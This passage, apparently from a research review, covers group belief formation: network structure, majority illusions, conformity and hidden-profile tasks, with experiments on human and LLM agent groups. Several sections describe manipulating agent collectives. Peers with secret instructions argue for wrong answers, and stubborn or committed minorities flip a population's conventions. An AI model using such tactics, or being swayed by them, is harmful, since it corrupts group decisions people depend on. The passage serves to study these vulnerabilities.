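The ring never did worse than the complete network in these simulations, but Rosenstock and colleagues point out that nobody knows which real communities face problems this hard. They also find it odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. A community could instead require a minimum amount of evidence before anyone drops a theory, or include some members who keep testing unpopular options. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, complete networks do better than rings when agents experiment often enough on their own.

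Very sparse networks can also keep a group from reaching the right consensus. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) simulates several networks, including one that changes over time to match data on real social contacts. Only the complete network ever reached a wrong consensus, and only on harder problems. But the network based on real contacts reached the right consensus less often than most of the others. Some random networks had split into separate parts, so if the agents in one part had all given up on the better option, they could never learn from the rest.

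Sparse networks aren't always better when agents see only one another's choices, either. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) proves that either a star or a complete network can be best, depending on the kind of private evidence the agents receive.

### Experiments in which more links helped

Experiments with people have mostly used a different task, in which groups search a large set of possible solutions. Everyone may copy a fairly good solution and stop looking for a better one. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) found that less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. But when Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16, well-connected groups did better, even on the kind of problem that was supposed to favour sparse networks.

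In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) suggest that whether sparse or dense networks do better depends on how people choose what to copy. They simulated 100 agents who looked at three contacts, copied a solution if it beat their own, and otherwise tried a small change of their own. Sparse networks did better when agents copied their most successful contact, because dense ones spread one decent solution to everyone too early, but dense networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. This second rule slows copying, so agents explore for longer, and it gave better results than the first in every network.

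The explanation fits Mason and Watts's experiments, whose participants were much more likely to copy a solution if several contacts shared it. However, Barkoczi and Galesic inferred this strategy from the published results and didn't test it on people. How well a network performs also depends on what agents do besides copying. In the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?*, a fully connected group did better than one arranged in a line if its members worked together for at least one round before they started copying.

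Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now concludes that the number of links has no simple relationship to true belief, and that the difficulty of the problem matters a great deal. The review lists Mason and Watts's study among those in which limiting information helped, but Mason and Watts reported the opposite.

### The majority illusion

Agents who see only their neighbours can also misjudge what the group thinks. Suppose eight people are choosing between A and B. Two of them are hubs who prefer B. The other six prefer A, and each is linked to both hubs and to one other A supporter. Each of the six therefore sees a two-to-one majority for B, which only a quarter of the group prefers. If the hubs don't change their minds and the others follow the majority of their contacts, all eight choose B.

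*The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2016) defines the majority illusion as the share of people who see a trait in most of their contacts even though it is rare in the whole network. It occurs because popular people appear among more people's contacts. For example, if heavy drinkers have more friends, students will overestimate how much other students drink.

Even a perfect reasoner can lose information this way. Suppose each of the eight preferences reflects an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. An A supporter who knows only her own signal and those of her three contacts has two signals for each option, so she should give A a 50% chance. If she knew all eight signals, she should be 96.7% confident in A.

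Lerman and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 people in which 5% had some trait. In the networks with the largest hubs, 60% to 80% of people could see the trait in more than half of their contacts. This illusion of a majority was strongest when the best-connected people had the trait and when hubs were mostly linked to people with few contacts. In real networks of political blogs, Twitter users and Enron emails, a trait held by 20% of members could look like a majority to as many as 60% to 70% of them. But Lerman and colleagues assigned the traits themselves and moved them towards the hubs, so these figures show how strong the illusion could be in such networks, not how often real opinions create it.

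Venema-Los, Christoff and Grossi (2025), in *On the graph theory of majority illusions*, ask which networks allow more than half of the members to see the wrong majority among their neighbours. Neither a ring nor a complete network does. In a ring, a misled person needs both neighbours to be in the minority, and each minority member has only two neighbours, so misled people can't outnumber the minority. But if ties count as misleading, the illusion is possible in every network. In a complete network of nine people split five to four, each of the five sees a tie, with four people on each side.

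### Information gerrymandering

Giving everyone the same number of links doesn't prevent the problem. Suppose 12 voters, six for A and six for B, each have two-way links to three others.

| Voters | Contacts for A | Contacts for B |
|---|---|---|
| Five A supporters | 2 | 1 |
| One A supporter | 0 | 3 |
| Four B supporters | 2 | 1 |
| Two B supporters | 0 | 3 |

The two camps are equally large and equally visible, but nine of the 12 voters see a majority for A among their contacts. If everyone votes with the majority they see, A wins nine to three. B's supporters are concentrated around the other three voters, who see only B supporters, though two each would have been enough for a majority. In the same way, a party wastes votes when it wins an electoral district by a huge margin.

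Alexander Stewart and colleagues (2019) called this information gerrymandering and tested it in voting games with 2,520 people. They put players in two parties of equal size and showed them how their contacts intended to vote. Players earned the most if their party won but nothing if neither side got enough votes, so those who seemed to be losing had a reason to switch. As predicted, the placement of links tilted the results towards one party. Venema-Los and colleagues note that this happened even when all players had the same number of connections.

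These voters had different interests, so neither result was correct. The group was irrational only in that its decision depended on who could see whom.

### Seven language models check facts

Language-model agents also agree faster when they have more links, but there is only weak evidence that the extra links make them less accurate. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had teams of seven agents judge 448 claims from the fact-checking website Snopes, 252 of them false. Each agent gave a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason.

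In a star and a three-level tree, the agent at the centre or top decided after one round of reports. In the other networks, each agent had two to six neighbours, and the group continued until all agents agreed or ten rounds had passed. After each round, software combined each agent's verdict with its neighbours' verdicts, weighted by confidence. A setting called α determined how much an agent's own verdict counted relative to each neighbour's.

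Han and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final verdict, the number of rounds until everyone agreed, and the average share of agents on the majority side. For the star and the tree, they measured the accuracy of the deciding agent and how many of the others agreed with it. The table gives accuracy and rounds to consensus for the networks without a central agent, at α = 0.75, the value that usually worked best.

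| Neighbours | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 75%, 5.8 rounds | 79%, 5.1 rounds | 78%, 5.6 rounds |
| 3 | 78%, 5.1 rounds | 82%, 4.7 rounds | 79%, 5.0 rounds |
| 4 | 78%, 4.3 rounds | 83%, 4.1 rounds | 81%, 4.2 rounds |
| 5 | 75%, 3.7 rounds | 84%, 3.5 rounds | 84%, 3.4 rounds |
| 6 (complete) | 78%, 3.8 rounds | 85%, 3.4 rounds | 83%, 3.2 rounds |

The complete network was at least as accurate as the ring for all three models. The differences are small and may be due to chance, since the standard errors are reported only as "below 0.09". With GPT-4o, the star was right 82% of the time and the tree 78%, compared with 70% for a single agent.

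Han and colleagues nevertheless warn that dense networks can produce confident mistakes. With GPT-4o, wrong verdicts held with high confidence were more common when agents had more neighbours and relied less on themselves. In one case, seven agents in a complete network judged the false claim that spiders run towards people for protection. Four were right at first, with confidence of about 0.6. Three rounds later, all seven were wrong, with confidence between 0.71 and 0.80.

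Han and colleagues attribute this to conformity, but the majority was right at first, so the agents did not simply follow it. If the software had only combined the initial verdicts, every agent that started with the right answer would have kept it at any value of α. The agents must have changed their verdicts after reading the others' reasons, and the three wrong agents had a plausible story about spiders seeking the nearest cover. Even at α = 1, where the software ignored neighbours' verdicts, the agents reached consensus faster when they had more neighbours' reports to read.

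Another weakness of the network comparison is that agents in denser networks also gave more weight to others. At α = 0.75 and equal confidence, two neighbours together get 40% of the weight and six get 67%. Han and colleagues also used old models, because their training had ended before Snopes checked the claims. Stronger models might be harder to persuade with a weak argument.

### Conventions in large populations

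Sometimes agents only need to agree, for instance on a name for something, and any choice will do. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the naming game. In each game, two linked agents choose one of two words, such as "she" or "he", and score if they match. Each agent remembers its last five games.

Passaro and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, too many to call a language model for every game. They instead used tables of the probability that GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B or Phi-4 would choose each word after every possible set of recent games. Earlier tests had shown that such tables closely reproduce the models' behaviour in groups. The agents played in fully mixed populations, where anyone could meet anyone, and in three sparser networks.

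For three of the four models, consensus was fastest in fully mixed populations and slowest when each agent had only four neighbours. With QwQ-32B, consensus was up to 12 times slower with four neighbours, but at most 1.8 times slower with 16.

The network rarely affected which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word usually won in every network. The clearest exception was GPT-4o with "she" and "he". In a population of 100,000, "she" always won when everyone could meet, and "he" always won when each agent had four neighbours. Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" in a fully mixed population, but always did when each had four fixed neighbours. That agreement disappeared when Passaro and colleagues kept reshuffling the neighbours, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly.

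Passaro and colleagues then tested how large a committed minority must be to overturn an established convention among 10,000 agents, when the minority's members always use the other word. In the network with the largest hubs, the median minority needed for an even chance of success was 2.6% of the population if it held the best-connected positions, 16% if its positions were random, and 35% if it held the least-connected ones.

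These three minorities take part in nearly the same share of games. Each game uses a randomly chosen link, so an agent with ten times as many links plays ten times as often. The best-connected 2.6% of agents fill about 16% of the places in games, and the least-connected 35% fill about 17%. Similarly, in a network with more evenly distributed links, the corresponding minorities are 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4% of agents, and each fills about 13% of the places. A minority's share of games therefore seems to predict its power much better than its share of agents does.

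Even randomly placed minorities often overturned a population's preferred word more easily in sparse networks than in fully mixed populations. To replace the word that Phi-4 agents preferred, a minority had to make up 29% of a fully mixed population but only 13% of a network in which each agent had four neighbours. Llama agents showed the opposite pattern, with thresholds of 24% in the fully mixed population and 31% in the network. A safety test in a fully mixed population can therefore overstate or understate how robust a networked population is.

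## How pressure to agree changes what agents say and believe

Agents in the naming game score points for matching, so they have a reason to agree regardless of who is right. People often have such a reason too. Conformity is a shift in what someone says or believes towards the majority's opinion, and in 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds. In informational conformity, a person treats the majority's opinion as evidence, and an information cascade needs only this kind. In normative conformity, a person goes along with the majority because disagreeing is unpleasant or has bad consequences for her, whether or not she thinks the majority is right.

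### Asch's lines

The best-known attempt to study normative conformity is the line experiment in Asch's (1956) *Studies of Independence and Conformity*. Each of 123 male college students joined a group of other students, usually seven to nine, who were all working for Asch. The group judged which of three lines was as long as a fourth. They did this 18 times, calling out their answers in turn, and the student spoke second to last. On each of 12 trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer, off by ¾ to 1¾ inches.

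Another 37 students wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, and only 0.7% of those answers were wrong. Students who faced the majority were wrong 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never made a mistake, and about as many erred on at least eight of the 12 trials, including six who erred on all 12.

Informational conformity is possible even in Asch's experiment, where he chose an easy task so that students could see the right answer for themselves. Suppose a student assumes that the others judge independently and are as reliable as people who answer alone. Once two of them have agreed on a different line, the odds are more than 100 to 1 that he is wrong. To trust his own eyes, he has to doubt one of those assumptions, for example by suspecting that the later speakers are copying the first. When Asch asked students why they had given wrong answers, some said the group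 had convinced them. Others had known the answer was wrong but felt uncomfortable disagreeing.

Private answers are a better test of normative conformity, because a student who answers privately has the same evidence but no audience. *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity* (Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner, 2014) reports that Deutsch and Gerard found the majority had less effect when people didn't have to answer publicly. That difference suggests normative conformity.

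A single ally also greatly reduced conformity. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* reports a drop of about 80% when one of Asch's helpers broke with the majority, which would lower an error rate of 37% to about 7%. If students had only been counting votes as evidence, one ally against six or more opponents should hardly have mattered. But an ally also gives the student evidence that his eyesight is fine, so this result doesn't completely separate the two explanations.

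One of Asch's comparisons is hard to explain if people conform only to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing. At one of the three colleges, the majority often included the student's friends, whom he would have to face afterwards. Yet students there made no more errors than those at the other two colleges, where most of the others were strangers. Asch found this puzzling, but that college also taught its students to value independence, which may have offset the extra pressure.

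### When nobody believes what everyone says

Normative conformity can make a whole group appear to hold an opinion that none of its members holds. People misstate what they want because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. This can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members privately reject a view but believe that most others accept it.

Suppose all nine members of a committee privately think a plan is bad, but each will object only after a certain number of others have. One member will object first, another needs one earlier objection, another needs two, and so on up to eight. The first objection is enough for the second member to object, those two are enough for the third, and so on until all nine have objected and the committee drops the plan.

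If the member who needed one other objector is replaced by someone who needs two, the first member still objects, but nobody will object second. The other eight stay silent and the plan passes, even though all nine still think it is bad and the average number of objectors they need has risen only from 4 to 4.11. Mark Granovetter used this kind of model in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and an almost identical one does not.

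Each silent member now sees one objector and seven other silent people. If she takes silence for support, she will conclude the plan is popular, which is a reasonable mistake if she doesn't know why the others are quiet. A secret ballot would correct this mistake immediately by revealing nine votes against the plan. But a ballot wouldn't break an information cascade, because people in a cascade sincerely believe the crowd is probably right.

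### Misreporting that makes a group more accurate

Hiding a private opinion can also help the group. Buechel and colleagues add normative conformity to DeGroot's model of repeated averaging. An agent whose true opinion is xᵢ, and whose neighbours' stated opinions average qᵢ, states

(1−δᵢ)xᵢ + δᵢqᵢ

where δᵢ is her degree of conformity. At zero she is honest, and as δᵢ approaches 1 she just repeats what her neighbours say. If sᵢ is the influence weight she would have in an honest group, her actual weight becomes

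(1−δᵢ)sᵢ / Σⱼ(1−δⱼ)sⱼ

An agent who conforms more loses influence, because the others hear less of what she really thinks. If everyone conforms to the same degree, the weights don't change.

In the star network of nine agents from earlier, the hub started with an estimate of 190 beans and everyone else with 100. With honest reports, they agreed on 132.4, although the plain average was 110. Now suppose the hub conforms with δ = 7/9, so it says 120 instead of 190, while the others remain honest. The outer agents each average the hub's 120 with their own 100 and get 110. The hub averages its true estimate of 190 with the eight estimates of 100 it hears and also gets 110. All nine agents now have equal influence on the consensus, so it carries as much information as nine independent estimates instead of 5.5.

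If the outer agents conform to that degree instead and the hub is honest, the hub's influence weight rises from 0.36 to 0.72, and the consensus is only as accurate as the average of 1.9 independent estimates. So conformity helps when the agents who conform have more influence than the accuracy of their estimates justifies. Buechel and colleagues cite evidence that real opinion leaders tend to conform less than other people, which is the opposite of what would make the consensus more accurate, unless the leaders are also better informed.

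### Nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions

Language-model agents can get stuck on an opinion that they would have rejected if their group had started evenly divided. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from cats or dogs to gun rights or gun control. In each of their main simulations, 50 agents ran on the same model. One agent at a time saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which opinion to support. It had no memory and didn't see its own previous opinion.

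Let m be the share of agents who support A minus the share who support B. De Marzo and colleagues found that, for almost all models and pairs, the chance that an agent chooses A is close to

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The majority force β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is the model's own bias towards A. The same equation describes how atoms in a magnet line up with one another and with an outside magnetic field.

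For example, take β = 2 and h = 0.2, a moderate bias towards A. In a large group, the equation gives these results.

| Share supporting A at the start | Chance that the next agent chooses A | Share supporting A in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 99% |
| 30% | 31% | 99% |
| 20% | 17% | 6% |

Support for A grows when the chance that a member chooses A is higher than A's current share, and shrinks when it is lower. With these numbers, the turning point is at about 28%. A group that starts below it ends up almost unanimously for B, even though its members would choose A more than two-thirds of the time if they saw an even split. This can happen only if β is above 1 and the bias toward A is small enough. At β = 2, a group with a bias above 0.27 would end up favoring A wherever it started.

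Traps were possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and 30% with a GPT model. When Gemma agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly divided always moved towards self-identification, but groups that started with 90% support for biological sex classification almost always stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups always ended up supporting renewables, however few agents did at the start.

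De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents were enough to flip a group of 50, which kept its new opinion after they left. On renewable energy, even with 225 stubborn agents, the group's opinion changed only while they were present. For some pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than a tenth of the group were enough.

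The shifts that De Marzo and colleagues call irreversible can be reversed if some agents stubbornly support the original option. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, their formula requires about 20 stubborn B supporters to move 50 agents from A to B. Once the group is stuck on B, two or three stubborn A supporters are enough to bring it back, because the agents are biased toward A.

In this study, "misaligned" means that a group ended up against its own usual tendency, which is harmless when the choice is between cats and dogs. De Marzo and colleagues estimated each bias from choices made in groups, so it may differ from what an agent would say alone. The prompt contained other agents' opinions but no facts or arguments, so the agents had little other basis for choosing. The commercial models ran with little or no reasoning, and Hashemi and colleagues found that reasoning models herd less.

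### Larger groups

Three of the same researchers, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, had already studied agreement when neither of two meaningless options is better, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026 under a slightly different title). Nobody told the agents to agree or rewarded them for it, but groups running on the most capable models usually agreed.

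Full agreement gets harder as a group grows. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), where β is the strength of the majority force. With N agents, about N × e^(−2β) of them would dissent at any time, so lasting unanimity requires β to be above roughly (log N)/2, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. The majority force also tends to weaken in larger groups, perhaps because the agents have a longer list to read.

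Groups stopped reaching agreement at about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents were still well above the threshold for reaching agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. The evidence at that size is thin, because the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents take to agree was measured in only one run. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo calls the result a basic ingredient of cooperation but cautions that it doesn't show agents can work together on complex tasks.

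More capable models followed the majority more closely here but herded less in the Music Lab experiment. The two results are compatible because agents could judge the songs by their lyrics, whereas the two options here were meaningless and the only information available was what others chose. Following the majority is then a sensible way to coordinate.

Group size has a different effect when agents meet in pairs and never see the whole group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with the naming game, four language models and 11 pairs of words. In their simulations, larger groups became more predictable. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had almost no initial preference, but the groups that reached agreement settled on "African" with these probabilities:

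| Agents | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide which word wins in a small group, but in a large group they average out, and the outcome depends on how agents respond to their recent games. Those responses can favour a word that the agents didn't favour at first. For example, Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with one agent or a small team can therefore be misleading about how a large population will behave.

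### Misleading peers

Conformity reduces accuracy when the majority is wrong. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent read five peers' answers and reasons before giving a final answer. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The questions tested academic knowledge, social bias and the choice of software tools.

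Five honest peers left the deciding agent's accuracy about the same or slightly higher. Most models also coped with one or two misleading peers, but accuracy collapsed when three of the five, a majority, were misleading. When all five were misleading, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A reasoning model in the deciding role was similarly vulnerable.

The misleading peers' apparent ability also mattered. Larger models were more persuasive than smaller ones from the same family, although the deciding agent could judge their ability only from what they wrote. When the deciding agent ran on a Qwen model, misleading peers running on Qwen2.5 14B sometimes did more damage than those running on GPT-4o, perhaps because the Qwen peers' style was more familiar.

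Ko and colleagues then used a single misleading peer and lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. When Qwen2.5 7B made the decision, accuracy on the social bias questions fell by three or four percentage points. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about ten points on questions whose text contained the answer, but hardly any on questions where the right response was that the text didn't contain it. Appeals to expertise or logic also misled the larger model on academic questions, but had little extra effect on the smaller one.

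These results don't prove that the deciding agent gave in to pressure. If five honest peers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 84% of the time, so an agent that is no more accurate than each peer should usually follow the majority. The deciding agent didn't know that some peers were trying to mislead it. Being swayed more by longer arguments is harder to justify, since three paragraphs of bad argument are no better evidence than one sentence. But a longer text can contain more plausible reasons, so even here the agent might have misjudged the evidence rather than given in to pressure.

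### Pressure or evidence?

Recent models seem to conform most when the majority's answer is already plausible to them. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to fill in the missing word in ten sentences. They repeated each question 100 times to measure how often each model used each word. They then had each model choose between pairs of words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

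| Word that ten others picked, against the model's favourite | Average rise in how often the model chose it |
|---|---|
| One the model had often used itself | 49 points |
| One it hadn't used, with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| One it hadn't used, with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| One it hadn't used, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

An agent that treats agreement as evidence would produce much the same pattern. If the others' answers multiplied the odds of a word by 20, a 2% chance would rise to 29%, but a 0.01% chance would rise only to 0.2%. Asch's students, by contrast, often accepted lines that were plainly the wrong length. Still, the pattern doesn't rule out pressure, because pressure might also fail when the majority's answer is absurd.

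The two explanations make different predictions, so an experiment could distinguish them by varying the penalty for disagreeing while keeping the evidence the same, and then varying the evidence while keeping the penalty the same.

| Change to the experiment | If agreement is only evidence | If disagreement is only costly |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer is secret | Same conformity | Less conformity |
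| The peers are future colleagues | Same conformity | More conformity |
| The peers picked their answers at random | No conformity | Same conformity |
| The peers are known to be more accurate | More conformity | Same conformity |

Experiments on the first two changes suggest that agents conform for reasons beyond the evidence their peers' answers provide. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, designed tasks to separate the two kinds of conformity and found signs of the normative kind in up to five of six models. The models' internal activity also suggested that different mechanisms produce the two kinds. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes models conforming more when their vote isn't anonymous, when it counts towards a performance review, or when they expect to go on working with the same peers, although none of these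 conditions makes the peers' answers better evidence.

That still doesn't mean the models feel pressure. They may have learned from human writing that people in such situations tend to agree, and produce the same behaviour without feeling anything. *In Search of Machine Normativity* suggests that conformity comes from this initial training on human writing, because later training to follow instructions reduced it, sharply in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and slightly in two other models. It proposes putting agents in groups whose members can reward or punish disagreement, and comparing models before and after the instruction training. This could show whether real consequences change agents' answers, but not whether the agents feel anything.

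## Why groups overlook evidence that only one member holds

Groups can settle on the wrong option without any pressure to conform if the facts that everyone knows are misleading. Suppose a committee of nine is choosing between A and B, which are at first equally likely to be better. There are 14 relevant facts, and each independently points to the better option 70% of the time, like the signals in earlier examples. Five facts favour B, and every member knows all five. The other nine favour A, and each member knows a different one.

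| Who is judging | Facts for A | Facts for B | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single member | 1 | 5 | 96.7% in B |
| Someone who knows all 14 facts | 9 | 5 | 96.7% in A |

This is a hidden profile, a decision task in which members can find the best answer only by combining facts they hold separately. All nine members reason correctly and prefer B. Majority voting worked well when nine agents had independent signals, but here the votes rest mostly on the same five facts, so a majority vote in effect counts each of those facts nine times.

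Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because the members are equally confident. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a smaller example, in which three people judge a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows a different exonerating one. Each therefore leans towards "guilty", although together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

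The committee members also have little reason to suspect a problem, because a member who is 96.7% sure of B should think there is about a 69% chance that a colleague's private fact favours B too.

### Which facts come up in discussion

The committee would get the right answer if it listed all 14 facts. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed a reason why discussions often fall short of this. A shared fact stays out of the discussion only if everyone fails to mention it, but a private fact stays out if one person does. If each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, a fact that n members know comes up with probability

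1 − (1−p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3, each shared fact has a 96% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁹) and each private fact has a 30% chance. On average, the committee hears 4.8 of the five facts for B and 2.7 of the nine for A. Every member prefers A only if at least six private facts come up, and the chance of that is 2.5%.

Talking for longer should help. In a second round like the first, the members mention an average of 1.9 new private facts but only 0.2 new shared ones, because they have already mentioned almost all the shared ones. The chance that at least six private facts have come up rises to 27%. James Larson and colleagues observed this shift towards private facts in real discussions. But groups often stop talking once they agree, and the members of this committee already agree when the discussion starts.

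Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007), in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, suggest that people may want to look consistent, feel expected to argue for their preference, or find such facts more credible. Some groups hardly discuss facts at all. When Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie asked groups to make an average of 36 decisions in 56 minutes, members mostly exchanged opinions.

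After a fact has come up, people repeat it more often if it is shared, and they judge it more credible because others can confirm it. It is reasonable to discount a fact that only one person can vouch for, but discounting many such facts can cancel their advantage in number. Suppose all 14 facts come up, and each member gives half weight to the private facts she hears from others. She counts her own fact as one and the other eight as four, for a total of five, which only equals the five facts for B. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* adds that people fail to correct for repetition, much like DeGroot's agents when they count the same estimate again.

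### Experiments with people

Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile had 16 facts. Other students had rated eight of candidate A's facts as positive, compared with four each for B and C. All three candidates had four negative facts. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When members received different parts of the profiles, only 18% of 38 groups did.

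In one version of the divided task, each student read about two of A's eight positive attributes and all four negative ones. Each also read about all four of B's positive attributes but only one negative one. Before the discussion, 25% preferred A and 61% preferred B. Afterwards, 20% preferred A and 75% preferred B, so the discussion strengthened the misleading first impression, even though Stasser and Titus had warned everyone that other members might have different information.

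This experiment had no objectively right candidate, but groups also do badly on tasks with a clearer answer. Brodbeck and colleagues report that groups without special help mostly solved between 0% and 30% of hidden profiles, in tasks that included medical diagnosis and criminal investigation. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information.

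Groups can overlook evidence that only one member holds even when their members' interests don't conflict. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave group members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, but groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

*Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much private information the group discussed, not on how much shared information. But sharing private information may not be enough. *Process gains in group decision making* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt) estimated that groups would still miss some hidden profiles even if nothing went wrong in the discussion, partly because people judge new facts in light of the option they already prefer.

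### What helps people find the answer

Brodbeck and colleagues cite experiments in which groups discussed more private facts, and solved hidden profiles more often, when members knew one another's areas of expertise. Members then know whom to ask and have a reason to believe an answer that nobody else can confirm. A general warning that members have different information is much less useful. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, report that it didn't reduce the bias towards shared facts.

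The evidence is mixed on whether groups decide better when members delay stating their preferences. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) cites research showing that groups make worse decisions when members know one another's preferences. But Greitemeyer and colleagues cite three studies in which requiring groups to collect all their information before anyone stated a preference did not reduce the bias towards shared facts. Members may still privately prefer an option and choose what to mention accordingly.

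Genuine disagreement is more promising. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members disagreed at the start discussed more and solved more hidden profiles, even when nobody initially preferred the best option. Stasser and Titus had expected the same benefit when they split students' initial preferences between candidates B and C, but they didn't find it.

Assigning people to disagree has had less consistent results. Greitemeyer and colleagues had members of three-person groups take turns arguing for each option. These groups discussed more facts, both shared and private, than groups that talked freely, and with practice they mentioned more private facts, but their decisions didn't improve significantly. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but also had more personal conflict. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites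 studies in which a language model acting as facilitator got people to share more information without improving their final decision.

### Sixty-five tasks for language models

Language-model agents can fail at hidden profiles in much the same way. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote three, adapted five from experiments with people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest.

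In one task, four agents must choose where to go in an emergency. They all know that West City and East Town have shelter and supplies, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

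The first two facts together mean the bridge will probably flood, and the last two suggest the way to the tunnel is blocked. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is therefore the best choice. This problem is harder than the committee's because the private facts matter mainly in pairs, so an agent who knows only the river level can't easily tell that it is important.

Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67% in groups and 98% alone. Models that reasoned better individually didn't reliably do better in groups, and some versions of GPT-5 gained almost nothing from discussion.

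Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people. When the information was divided among them, people were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for those who had all the facts from the start. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 23.3% and 73.3%, so dividing the information lowered the model's accuracy considerably more.

Li and colleagues changed how the discussion worked on 18 tasks to find out whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them.

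| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Another agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Guided exchange before voting | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Everyone reveals all their facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Agents who received all the facts almost always used them correctly, so most of the failure came from not sharing them. In the guided exchange, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. This worked well even though nobody told the agents that their information differed. The gains may not be as large on other tasks, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% on the full benchmark with ordinary discussion but only 17.3% on these 18 tasks.

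Li and colleagues conclude that agents don't consider what others might know but haven't said. Agreeing quickly would be sensible if everyone had the same facts, and the instructions didn't tell the agents that their facts differed. But a mistaken assumption about who knows what explains only part of the failure. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their accuracy from a little over 20% to 37%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 47%, still far below the 73% for a single agent with all the facts.

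Disagreement helped some models and hurt others. On the same three tasks, instructing one agent to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

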